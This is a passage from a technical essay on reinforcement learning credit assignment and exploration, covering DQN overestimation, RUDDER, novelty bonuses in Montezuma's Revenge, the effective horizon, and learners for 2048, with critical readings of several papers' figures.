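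### Errors that accumulate along the chain

Each bootstrapped step adds the error of one more estimate. The max operator biases these errors upwards because it picks the highest estimate, which is often too high. Suppose that every corridor position had two equally good moves and that the network's prediction for each were 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. The higher prediction would be too high in three cases out of four, an average overestimate of 0.05. With discounting, this adds up to 0.86 over 19 steps, slightly more than the first move's true value. An equal overestimate for every action leaves the choice of move unchanged, but in practice some actions are overestimated more than others.

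Double DQN reduces this bias by using the trained network to choose the best next action and the frozen copy to estimate that action's value. A chance overestimate then matters less, because it has to occur in both networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports scores for two games with late rewards. In Bowling, the score rose from 42 to 71, compared with 155 for a human. In Private Eye, it fell from 1,788 to 670, compared with 69,571 for a human. So reducing the overestimates did not solve the problem of late rewards.

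In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied how errors accumulate in a task they called the combination lock. The task is a corridor of 256 to 4,096 states in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted. They trained a one-step DQN and a 64-step DQN on fixed data that covered the task evenly, so neither had to explore.

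The one-step DQN's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both agents' predictions were about equally close to their own training targets, but the one-step agent's were much further from the true Q-values. The errors also grew with distance from the goal. Training loss can therefore be low even when the values are far from correct. Park and colleagues tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates, but these helped little or not at all. They acknowledge that some untested combination of settings might still work.

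Park and colleagues' main experiment tested whether more data fixes long-horizon failure. They chose four difficult simulated tasks: arranging cubes with a robot arm, pressing buttons to solve two versions of the puzzle Lights Out, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned from recorded behaviour, with between one million and one billion transitions per task. The largest datasets were 1,000 times the usual size for such research. The researchers also made the tasks easier in ways unrelated to the horizon, such as giving the agents exact positions instead of images and not requiring them to reach goals unlike those in the data.

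None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped somewhat on some tasks, but the method still mastered none of them. The data were probably not the cause, because the same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

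Park and colleagues replaced one-step targets with n-step targets in one method, keeping the network and training objective the same, and results improved substantially on many of the tasks. This is good evidence that long chains of estimates were part of the problem. On the cubes, it was hard to get any success without also splitting the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses the actions to reach it. This split helped even a learner that only imitated the recordings and estimated no values, so errors in the values cannot be the whole explanation. Their own method, SHARSA, both shortens the chain and splits the policy. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method reached 100% on all of them.

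An agent that plays 2048 has an easier problem than these robots because a crowded board soon reduces the points the agent earns, whereas the robots received a reward only for reaching the goal.

### The divers in Seaquest

Several of these problems can occur in one game, as an early case study of the Atari game Seaquest shows. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. A hit earns points at once, but divers earn points only after the player has collected six and brought them to the surface. The study, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), reports scores of about 5,000 for DQN and about 100,000 for human experts.

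Researchers recorded the network's internal activity in 120,000 game states and examined how it grouped them. The value estimates closely followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies, but did not rise when the agent collected a diver or could reach one. The agent never collected more than two divers and sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. It had learned to avoid surfacing without a diver on board, a mistake that immediately loses a life.

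Zahavy and colleagues attributed the agent's difficulty with the divers to the sparse, delayed reward, and added that reward clipping shrinks the bonus. Exploration was also a problem. An agent that never collects more than two divers never receives the reward for six, so better credit assignment cannot help it learn from that reward.

Later agents learned from the same game score and did far better. DeepMind's R2D2, a Q-network agent from 2019, scored nearly a million points on Seaquest. It combined five-step targets, prioritised replay, unclipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.997 with a network with memory. It also trained on far more play than the original DQN, so the result does not show which change mattered most. But it does show that an agent can learn to play Seaquest very well from the game's score.

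### Dividing a final reward among the moves

Another kind of repair changes when the agent receives the reward and keeps the total the same. RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. The agent plays complete games and stores them.
2. A second network learns to predict the final return from the moves so far. It is an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of it.
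3. Each move's new reward is the change in this prediction from the step before.

In the corridor, an agent that makes 5% of its moves wrongly completes 36% of its walks. Without discounting, a perfect predictor would output 0.36 at the start, 0.38 after a correct first move and 0 after a wrong one. The new reward for the first move is the change in this prediction, either +0.02 or −0.36, so the agent can learn the difference between the moves without waiting for 19 refreshes. Over a complete walk, the initial 0.36 and all the changes still add up to 1 point.

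Because the totals stay the same, the best policies do too, even if the predictor is poor. With a perfect predictor, the expected future reward is zero, so the agent can compare moves by averaging their immediate rewards. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policies, but it adds to the original reward instead of replacing it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning can therefore remain exponentially slow.

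In one test of RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues used a task that combines a delayed reward with a misleading one. The best pair of opening moves loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end of 20 moves, for a total of 100. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing more. As the delay increased, RUDDER's learning time grew far more slowly than that of λ-return methods and several kinds of reward shaping. The researchers describe this difference as exponential. All these learners used tables, so the comparison did not involve the errors of a large Q-network.

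Adding RUDDER to PPO improved the average score over training on 34 of 52 Atari games and at least doubled it on 11. The gains were large on the games with the longest delays.

| Game | Delay, in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 77 | 199 |
| Frostbite | 90 | 331 | 2,669 |
| Private Eye | 180 | 899 | 1,429 |
| Venture | 150 | 90 | 910 |

These are the best scores during training, averaged over three runs. The score for Private Eye is still a tiny fraction of the human score of 69,571. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the agent has to find a delayed reward before RUDDER can redistribute it. They also considered Q-learning less suitable than PPO for the Atari games because the Q-values change whenever the predictor redistributes the reward differently, so RUDDER is not simple to add to a DQN.

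*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several later methods that simplify the redistribution. One learns a reward for every step so that the rewards add up to the return, another divides the return equally among all steps, and a third fits the return from a random selection of steps.

Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020), in *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning*, pass each reward back to the unrewarded moves before it and subtract a fixed penalty when the game ends. After tuning, this improved the agents they tested on more than 65% of 30 Atari games. Their proof that the penalty preserves the ranking of policies relies on it lowering every policy's total by the same amount, which is correct only without discounting. With γ below 1, a later penalty lowers the total less, so the penalty favours policies that survive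 longer.

A newer method compares successes with failures. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, consider tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They add a bonus to the reward at every step:

reward = outcome + λ · clip( log( w⁺ / w⁻ ) )

Here w⁺ is how often successful attempts contained this action in this state at this step, and w⁻ is the same frequency for failed attempts. The factor λ sets the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the λ in λ-returns. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β.

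When 5% of moves in the corridor are wrong, the correct first move occurs in every success and in 92% of failures, so the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies is only 0.08. The correct nineteenth move also occurs in every success but in only 3% of failures, which gives a logarithm of 3.5 before clipping. Wrong moves occur only in failures and get −β. On a robot, exact states almost never repeat, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones and calculate the ratio from its output. They keep updating the classifier as the robot practises.

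Tsao and colleagues tested the method mainly on robots that could already do the task some of the time. One ran π₀, a control model with 3.3 billion parameters that initially succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts at four simulated tasks. With the bonus, it reached 90% success in roughly half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method reached more than 80% success on three tasks. Training with only the outcome reward produced no improvement on two of them. Penalising the steps of failed attempts also mattered, since learning slowed as they mixed successes into the set of failures. When the robot started untrained but had 200 successful demonstrations to learn from, an older imitation method did as well as theirs.

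Tsao and colleagues prove that the bonus preserves the best policies, but only for environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result. There, an action that once led to success can do so again. The proof does not cover 2048, where a poor slide may appear in a winning game because lucky tiles followed it. The method also needs some successes to compare with the failures.

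Without such a proof, rewards for partial progress risk rewarding failed attempts. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), which trains agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, began with a reward based on the number of automatic checks an attempt passed. An audit of 4,352 attempts found that failed ones had received 50.09% of the total reward. Forty-eight of the failed attempts had passed every check the grader ran on the task itself but had not met the final condition for success. The revised reward is always below 1 for a failure and at least 1 for a success. The agent still receives it only at the end of an attempt, so the credit assignment problem remains.

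## When exploration rarely reaches a reward

An agent cannot credit a reward to any move if it has never received that reward. The agent in the 20-position corridor avoided this problem because its replay buffer already contained complete walks. Without them, an agent first has to find the reward by exploring.

### A lock with twenty choices

To reach the reward, the agent must then make 20 correct two-way choices in a row. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts. Attempts last about two moves on average, so a million of them take about two million moves, a small part of a 50-million-move training run. But each extra position doubles the number of attempts needed. With 30 positions, the agent would need about two billion moves on average to find the reward once.

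DQN usually explores with an *ε-greedy* policy, which makes a random move with probability ε, but this does little better. Before the first reward, the network's predictions contain no information about the code, so the agent's preferred action at each position is as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose it is wrong at 10 of the 20 positions. At ε = 0.1, the agent takes the other action only 5% of the time, so its chance of opening the lock is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 17 trillion. A network that starts with better preferences has a higher chance, but the average over all possible sets of preferences is still 1 in 2²⁰. Small random deviations can improve a route that already earns some reward, but they seldom find a long route before the agent has earned any.

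The agent does far better if it systematically tries what it has not tried before. Suppose it keeps its values in a table, gives every untried action a value of 1, and always takes the action with the highest value. Each wrong action fails once and its value drops to 0, so the agent never repeats it and opens the lock within 21 attempts. This is *optimistic initialisation*, which Guei and colleagues use in 2048. It is harder with a neural network, because lowering the value of one action also lowers the values of similar untried actions. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) tested a version of it on five Atari games that are hard to explore. It helped in Freeway but performed about as well as DQN in the other four.

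### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and in the first one the explorer has to use ladders and a rope and avoid a skull to reach a key, which opens a door. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions and that DQN's mean score is 0, compared with 4,753 for a human.

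The room is easier to solve than a lock with 70 choices, because many routes lead to the key and a wrong step is often harmless. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. A replay buffer of a million transitions would therefore contain only a few successes at a time, and DQN would have to carry each reward back through about 70 moves. DQN's score of 0 reflects weak credit assignment as well as weak exploration. Burda and colleagues also report that several agents without special exploration methods reliably score about 2,500.

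### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

One way to get further is to add a bonus to the reward when the agent reaches something new. In a small environment, the agent can count its visits N to each state and receive a bonus proportional to 1/√N. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so such counts would be almost useless. Bellemare and colleagues instead used a model that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. If this probability is ρ before a visit and ρ′ after it, the *pseudo-count* is

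N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Another visit to a familiar screen barely changes its probability, so the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is large. A rise in probability from 0.004 to 0.004995 gives a pseudo-count of 4. The bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.025 at a pseudo-count of 4 and 0.0005 at 10,000.

Bellemare and colleagues added this bonus to a Double DQN whose targets also included the full observed return. Within 50 million frames, the agent consistently got through 15 rooms. One run was regularly scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Burda and colleagues list the method's mean score as 3,700.

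Burda and colleagues' *random network distillation* (RND) computes an exploration bonus without counts. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar.

Earlier bonuses often used the error in predicting the next screen, but this error stays high wherever the next screen depends on chance. An agent with such a bonus could spend all its time in front of a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge, where their emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent with a next-screen bonus scored 400. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next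 step would take it through the doorway. RND avoids this problem because the numbers it has to predict depend only on the current screen.

Burda and colleagues added RND to PPO and estimated future bonuses separately from the future game score, which let them use a different discount factor for each. Raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but also raising the discount factor for the bonuses made the results worse. The estimate of future bonuses continued past the end of a game, so that the risk of dying would not discourage the agent from exploring. The mean score was 8,152 with RND and 2,497 with PPO alone.

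A newer bonus rewards improvement in the agent's predictions rather than prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent with this bonus began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### How Agent57 chooses a discount factor and a bonus

A novelty bonus that helps in one game can distract the agent in another, and the best discount factor also varies between games. Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) therefore learns with many combinations of bonus weight β and discount factor at once. Its reward is the game reward plus β times the bonus. The bonus is based on how new a screen is within the current episode, multiplied by a factor of 1 to 5 that depends on how new the screen is over all of training, as measured by RND.

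The agent has 32 pairs of β and γ. β ranges from 0 to 0.3, and γ from 0.99 to 0.9999, which corresponds to discount horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps. Pairs with a large β have a lower γ than pairs with a small β, because novelty bonuses arrive at almost every step, while game rewards may be far apart. The agent learns Q-values for every pair, using one network for the game reward and another for the bonus.

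Agent57 plays 256 copies of the game in parallel. At the start of each game, every copy chooses one pair and keeps it until the end. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the pair with the highest value of

average score with this pair + 1/√(number of games with this pair)

Both terms cover only the copy's last 160 games, because older scores come from an older network. The second term favours pairs the copy has seldom tried recently. Each pair trains the agent on a different return, but the scores are undiscounted and exclude the novelty bonus. The choice therefore depends on the result designers care about. In Skiing, the agent soon settled on a high discount factor. In several other games, it first favoured large bonuses with short horizons and later moved to smaller bonuses with longer horizons.

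Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. It scored 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge. R2D2, which has no novelty bonus, scored 3,000 when it could choose its discount factor adaptively, as Agent57 does, so an adjustable horizon was not enough in this game. The adaptive choice was not the main source of the gain here either. A version with the novelty bonus and separate networks but no adaptive choice scored 11,540, although the gap is smaller than the variation between Agent57's own runs. Agent57 also needed a great deal of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its results at 90 billion frames and tests a successor, MEME, at no more than one billion.

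### Restarting from the furthest point

An agent with a novelty bonus still has to play its way back to the edge of the area it knows before it can explore further. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that removes this step by saving the game. The method keeps an archive of the places it has reached, restores one, makes random moves from there and saves any new places it finds. In the 20-step lock, an agent that always returned to the furthest position would need about 40 tries on average, two for each position.

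Go-Explore groups game states into cells so that it does not save every slightly different screen. Its mean score in Montezuma's Revenge was 43,763 without game-specific information and 666,474 with it. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), the cells that use this information contain the level, the room, the keys and the explorer's approximate position. The best run scored over 18 million.

*Go-Explore* then turns the recorded routes into a policy. The agent starts practising near the end of a route, and its starting point moves back as it improves. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), a later version substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million points. The test software had to be fixed for this, because the game's score counter rolls over at a million, which gave the agent a reward of −1 million.

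Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of the game in groups. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for 3 to 20 steps. When a copy loses a life, the algorithm replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy in its group. If scores are tied, it chooses the copy with the highest RND error, and the search failed without this tie-breaker.

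Mhammedi and Cohan then trained policies on the routes they had found. The policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best run reached 263,111. They list MEME's score as 9,429. They describe the method as free of game-specific knowledge, but they added a rule to stop the search from exploiting a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Once the algorithm could restart from saved positions, finding the rewards took far fewer resources than training the policies.

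Progress without saved positions has been slower. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado presented Wayfarer, which learns from a single stream of play. It learns Q-values for the 18 basic actions and for ten *options*, skills that last five moves on average. It trains these skills to change slowly varying features of the game, which tends to carry the explorer between regions. A few options can take him to the first key.

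After 200 million frames, Wayfarer's mean score was 4,187, slightly below the human score. Rainbow, a DQN with several improvements, averaged 40. DreamerV3, which learns from imagined play and runs several copies of the game, averaged 1,829. Agents that can restart from saved positions far exceed human play in Montezuma's Revenge, but an agent limited to one ordinary stream of play only comes close.

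### The effective horizon

In most games, random moves find at least some rewards. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much an agent can learn from those rewards. They started with the Q-values of a purely random policy, which give the average return after an action if every later move is random. Always taking the action with the highest such Q-value was optimal in 104 of 155 short deterministic games. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 games, but in only 15 of the other 51.

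In some games, the agent has to look further ahead. It can try every sequence of k actions and follow each one with m games of random play, called playouts. The *effective horizon* combines the lookahead with the number of playouts needed to find the best actions:

H = k + log_A m

A is the number of actions, and k is the value that makes H smallest. The logarithm converts playouts into equivalent steps of lookahead, because each extra step multiplies the work by A.

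In the 20-step lock, one step of lookahead is enough in principle, because random play can succeed after the correct first move but never after the wrong one. But after the correct move it succeeds only once in 2¹⁹ playouts on average, so the effective horizon is about 1 + 19 = 20, the full length of the lock. Suppose instead that the agent earned 1 point for every correct move before its first mistake and received the total only after move 20. Random play would then earn about 2 points on average after a correct first move and 0 after a wrong one. A few playouts would be enough to distinguish the two moves, so the effective horizon would be short even though the reward is just as late.

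The designer sets the discount horizon, but the effective horizon depends on the game and its rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon without discounting. Raising γ lengthens the discount horizon but leaves the lock's effective horizon at about 20.

DQN found an optimal policy in 117 of the 155 games. Laidlaw and colleagues used the effective horizon to estimate how many steps DQN would need, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual number, compared with 0.58 for the best older measure. The effective horizon's advantage was much smaller in predicting whether DQN would succeed at all. Its accuracy was 86%, compared with 85% for two older measures and 75% for always predicting success.

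The games lasted at most 200 steps, and the calculation requires a complete table of their states. It also leaves out a neural network's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues left random environments, such as 2048, to future work.

### Did frequent rewards rescue DQN in Super Mario?

Ponnock and Ho's *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (June 2026) appears to show that DQN depends heavily on frequent rewards. They rebuilt the game's first level as a grid. In a version with only ground, pipes, gaps and a staircase, DQN reached the flagpole in 10.6% of the last 500 training games. After they added bricks worth 1 point and question blocks worth 3, it did so in 93.4%. They concluded that the first version had too few intermediate rewards, so deaths, at −50 points each, flooded the replay buffer.

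Their own figures cast doubt on this explanation. The first version already gave 0.5 points for every step to the right. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, won almost every game there, with an average return of 193.9. Reaching the flagpole gave 100 of those points, so the other 94 came from nearly 190 rewarded steps. In the version with blocks, DQN hit about five blocks per game, for about 14 points, so the blocks hardly changed how often it received a reward.

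Exploration was not the obstacle either, since three tabular learners, including SARSA, won at least 98.8% of their games in the first version with the same rewards and ε-greedy exploration. Deaths made up only about 1% of DQN's transitions late in training, although each one carried a large penalty. Each failed game contains only one death, and DQN's average return of 13 implies that its failed games lasted more than 80 steps on average.

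Ponnock and Ho also changed the network's inputs. In the first version, the network received only Mario's column, his row and the phase of his jump. The version with blocks added 56 values describing the blocks around him. A network can't easily learn from a column number alone to make Mario jump in one column and not in the next, and nearby blocks could serve as landmarks. The improvement may therefore come from the extra inputs, the extra rewards or both. Training DQN with the 56 values but no points for blocks would help separate these effects.

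### Keeping a key or opening a door

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys instead of using them on earlier doors to earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this, because the novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points. The points for the early doors are a misleading reward, like the points for the sideways slide in 2048.

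More exploration eventually removes even that small bonus. An agent that has often stood at an early door with the key, and often been past it without one, receives almost no bonus in either position. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on novelty alone, the agents found many of the game's rewards but had no incentive to keep collecting them once doing so became repetitive. A novelty bonus can lead an agent to both sides of the door, but the agent has to learn which position is better from the score or, as in some experiments on this game, from human feedback.

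## What different learners get out of the 2048 score

Programs that learn 2048 from the score alone average from about 1,400 points to more than 600,000, yet MergeRL is based on the claim that the score lacks information about long-term strategy.

### Four agents with 5,000 games each

The evidence for the claim comes from the weak end of this range. Saligram and colleagues trained four agents for 5,000 games each and tested each on 1,000. The agents were the plain DQN, the PPO agent and two more elaborate variants of DQN. One variant, QR-DQN, predicts 51 quantiles of the return for each slide, so it learns how widely the results vary as well as their average. It also has convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of the board.

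Horizon-DQN, their own design, departs from the plain DQN in many ways at once:

- It predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns.
- It computes one value for the board and, separately, how much better or worse each slide is than the average slide.
- Its targets include several observed rewards, and it picks the next slide in the way Double DQN does.
- It replays whole sequences of moves and favours those with large errors.
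- An LSTM carries information forward from earlier moves.
- Random noise in the network's weights, whose size the agent learns, replaces ε-greedy exploration.

| Agent | Training games | Average score | Highest score | Test games with a 2048-tile or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 1,443 | 3,988 | 0 |
| PPO | 5,000 | 1,831 | 5,756 | 0 |
| QR-DQN | 5,000 | 3,479 | 8,660 | 0 |
| Horizon-DQN | 5,000 | 5,694 | 18,210 | 89 of 1,000 |
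| Horizon-DQN | 9,000 | 6,536 | 41,828 | 131 of 1,000 |

After the same number of games, Horizon-DQN averaged about four times as many points as the plain DQN. Both learned from the score, so the gap suggests that how much can be learned from it depends a lot on the learner. It isn't clear which of the changes helped, because Horizon-DQN includes all of them. The LSTM seems the least likely to have helped, since a 2048 board shows everything that affects the rest of the game, so there is no need to remember earlier boards.

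Saligram and colleagues blame one-step bootstrapping for the early stall of both DQN and PPO. This cannot be right for their PPO agent, because it used λ = 0.95, which averages over targets about 20 steps long.

The agents also moved differently. Horizon-DQN slid right or up in 88% of its moves after 5,000 games, and left or down in 95% after 9,000. Either pair of directions keeps the large tiles near one corner. The plain DQN chose each direction between 24.6% and 25.6% of the time. That looks more like aimless play than greedy play, but greedy play is also possible, because a player who always took the most points and broke ties at random would also use the four directions about equally.

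The plain DQN of Saligram and colleagues had at least learned something, since it reached a 256-tile or larger in 81% of games. Li and Peng (2021) found in *Playing 2048 With Reinforcement Learning* that random play did so in only 7%. Favouring some directions is not enough for strong play, since the PPO agent almost never slid right but never built a 1024-tile.

### Figures that conflict with the scoring rules

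The scores in this experiment are inconsistent with its tile counts. Building a 2048 tile takes at least 18,432 points, even if every new tile is a 4. Horizon-DQN built one in 89 of its test games, but its highest reported score is 18,210.

The averages have the same problem. The plain DQN's largest tile was 64 in 78 games, 128 in 114, 256 in 679 and 512 in 129. Building those tiles alone earns an average of 1,598 points per game if every new tile is a 4, and about 1,810 if one new tile in ten is a 4, as is usual. The reported average is 1,443. With the usual share of 4s, all five averages in the table are too low for the tile counts.

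The scores and the tile counts may come from different sets of games. The agents rank in the same order on both measures, so the ranking is more reliable than the averages.

The reward also differed slightly from the score. Saligram and colleagues write that they used no reward shaping, but their settings include a "monotonicity bonus" with a weight of 0.01 for rows and columns whose tiles are in order. This bonus encourages the strategy that the score supposedly cannot teach. It was evidently too weak to give the plain DQN a preferred corner, but because of it, Horizon-DQN's corner habit isn't clean evidence of what the score alone can teach.

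### Learning the values of afterstates

Much stronger programs learn from the score by valuing afterstates, the positions between the player's slide and the new tile. They use bootstrapping, like a Q-network, but they also use the rules of the game. At each move, such a program takes these steps:

1. For every legal slide, it computes the points and the afterstate.
2. It adds the points to its current value for the afterstate and makes the slide with the highest total.
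3. The game adds a random tile.
4. The program finds its best slide on the new board, which gives the next points r′ and the next afterstate x′.
5. It corrects its value for the earlier afterstate x:

V(x) ← V(x) + α( r′ + V(x′) − V(x) )

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If V(x) is 5,000, the next slide earns 64 points, V(x′) is 5,100 and α is 0.1, the error is 164 and V(x) rises to 5,016.4. There is no discount factor, so the program estimates all the points still to come in the game. When the game ends, the target is 0.

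This makes the problem easier than it is for a Q-network, which also has to learn the immediate points for each of its four outputs.

Most of these programs store their values in an *n-tuple network*, which is a set of lookup tables. The designer picks several groups of n cells, such as the four cells of the top row. Each group has a table with one number for every pattern of tiles that could appear in it. To value a board, the program looks up each group's current pattern and adds the numbers. If the top row holds a 32, a 2 and two empty cells, its table contributes the number stored for that pattern.

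With 16 possible contents per cell, a four-cell table has 65,536 entries and a six-cell table about 16.8 million. The program splits each correction equally among the entries it just used and changes no others. With eight groups, the 16.4-point increase in the example would add about 2 points to each of eight entries.

Designers usually have the program read every table eight times, once for each rotation and reflection of the board, so that what it learns about one corner applies to all four.

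### Q-values and afterstates with the same tables

*Temporal Difference Learning of N-Tuple Networks for the Game 2048* (Szubert and Jaśkowski, 2014) compared three learners that used the same 17 groups of four cells. The first learned Q-values, with a separate set of tables for each slide direction. The second learned the values of states, so it had to average over as many as 30 possible next boards to judge a slide. The third learned the values of afterstates. Each learner had 30 training runs of 500,000 games, without discounting.

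| What the program learned | Average score | Games with a 2048-tile | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | 20,505 | 50% | 0.9 hours |
| State values | 48,930 | 87% | 6.8 hours |
| Afterstate values | 51,321 | 91% | 2.2 hours |

All three learners trained on the same score and used tables of the same shape, but the afterstate learner averaged two and a half times as many points as the Q-learner. Szubert and Jaśkowski note that the Q-learner was still improving when training ended. It had four times as many entries to fill, and each move trained only one of its four sets of tables. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning was slower, but not that it would have stayed behind with more training.

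Even the Q-learner averaged about 14 times as many points as the plain DQN of Saligram and colleagues, though it also trained on 100 times as many games. Q-learning itself evidently does not limit a program to 256-tiles and 512-tiles.

Szubert and Jaśkowski then gave the afterstate learner larger tables, including some for groups of six cells, and trained it on a million games. It averaged 99,916 points and built a 2048-tile in 97% of games. According to the game's creator, people had done this in about 1% of their games. The program considered only the four possible slides at each move, and played a whole game in 23 milliseconds.

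The n-tuple networks learned which patterns were good only from the points, because every entry in their tables started at zero. A designer chose the groups of cells, which makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and one could count that choice as human knowledge.

### From 309,000 to 625,000 points

The strongest results come from Guei and colleagues, who also measured how much each addition contributes in their paper on optimistic learning. They started with an afterstate learner that used eight groups of six cells and one set of tables for the whole game, with no search and initial values of zero. After 100 million games, it averaged 309,208 points and built a 16384-tile in 85% of its games. This is the clearest evidence against the claim about the score, since the learner learned only from the points.

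| Program | Average score | Games with a 32768-tile |
|---|---|---|
| Afterstate learner, initial values of 0 | 309,208 | 0% |
| Initial values of 320,000 | 361,471 | 22% |
| Adaptive learning rates for the last tenth of training | 370,194 | 22% |
| Separate tables for boards with a 16384-tile | 404,288 | 30% |
| Six-ply search | 586,583 | 65% |
| Tile-downgrading | 625,377 | 72% |

Each row keeps the additions of the rows above it.

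The initial values of 320,000 are a form of optimistic initialisation, which leads the program to try unfamiliar patterns even though it always chooses the slide with the highest total.

Random moves do not work nearly as well in 2048. Guei and colleagues cite earlier attempts in which ε-greedy exploration clearly harmed learning. This is likely because one random slide can move the largest tile out of its corner and ruin a position that took thousands of moves to build.

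Without the optimistic values, the program never built a 32768-tile in its tests. So exploration can matter even in a game that gives points on almost every move. A program that always loses before that tile never experiences the rewards beyond it, and the random new tiles did not provide enough variety for the program to reach it.

The adaptive learning rates come from a method called *temporal coherence learning*. For each table entry, the program keeps the sum of its past errors and the sum of their sizes, and multiplies the learning rate by the absolute value of the first sum divided by the second. If an entry's errors have been +10, −6, +4 and −4, the sums are 4 and 24, so the program multiplies the rate by 4/24, or one sixth. The rate stays high when errors are consistently in one direction, and falls when they keep changing sign, because such errors are mostly noise and call for smaller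 corrections.

Search then made the largest difference. A one-ply player compares only the afterstates of its four slides. *Expectimax search* looks further ahead from each afterstate. It averages over the possible new tiles, takes the best slide after each one, and applies the learned values at the end of the chosen depth. This corrects some of the errors in those values, but the search still maximizes only points. At six plies, the program made about 2.5 moves per second.

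*Tile-downgrading* handles boards too rare for the tables to have learned well. When a board contains a 32768-tile or larger and lacks some smaller tile, such as a 256, the program halves every tile above 256. It then searches from the altered board, which resembles many boards from its training, and makes the chosen slide on the real board.

With everything except the search, the program averaged 412,785 points. Removing only the optimistic values from the full program lowered its average to 592,390. But Guei and colleagues tested the six-ply versions on few games, so the averages with and without optimistic values are each uncertain by about 40,000 points. The evidence that optimism helps is stronger for the one-ply program.

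### Deep networks that learn from the same points

These results might only show that lookup tables suit 2048. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) describes both weak and strong results with deep networks.

The weak ones come from an attempt he and his colleagues published in 2016. They adapted the network from the Atari experiments to the 4×4 board and trained one version for 100,000 games. They compared it with a player that moved at random and a greedy player that always took the most immediate points. The random player never built a 1024-tile, and the greedy one never built a 2048-tile. The trained networks did better than both, and one game ended with a 4096-tile and more than 50,000 points. Learning afterstate values again worked better than learning Q-values.

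Guei later attributed the weak results to a network that was too simple and had too little training. Results from Kiminori Matsuzaki, who trained a much larger convolutional network to value afterstates, support this explanation. His network averaged 228,100 points with one-ply lookahead and did better than n-tuple networks with the same number of weights.

Stochastic MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches with that model instead of applying the game's rules. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, which introduces the program, reports that it matched or exceeded the best earlier results in several games, including 2048. One network turns the board into a list of numbers. Others predict which slides are good, the value of the position, the afterstate that follows a slide, and the probability of each random event.

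| Learner | Positions in training | Search when playing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.7 billion | One-ply | 228,100 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7 billion | Two-ply | 367,024 |
| Stochastic MuZero | 10 billion | About 100 simulations | About 250,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | 100 billion | About 100 simulations | About 510,000 |
| Guei's variant of MuZero | 10 billion | 3 simulations | 359,721 |
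| Guei's variant of MuZero | 10 billion | 50 simulations | 394,645 |

Guei's variant needed only three simulations per move in training. More simulations made the trained program worse, which he found surprising and could not explain.

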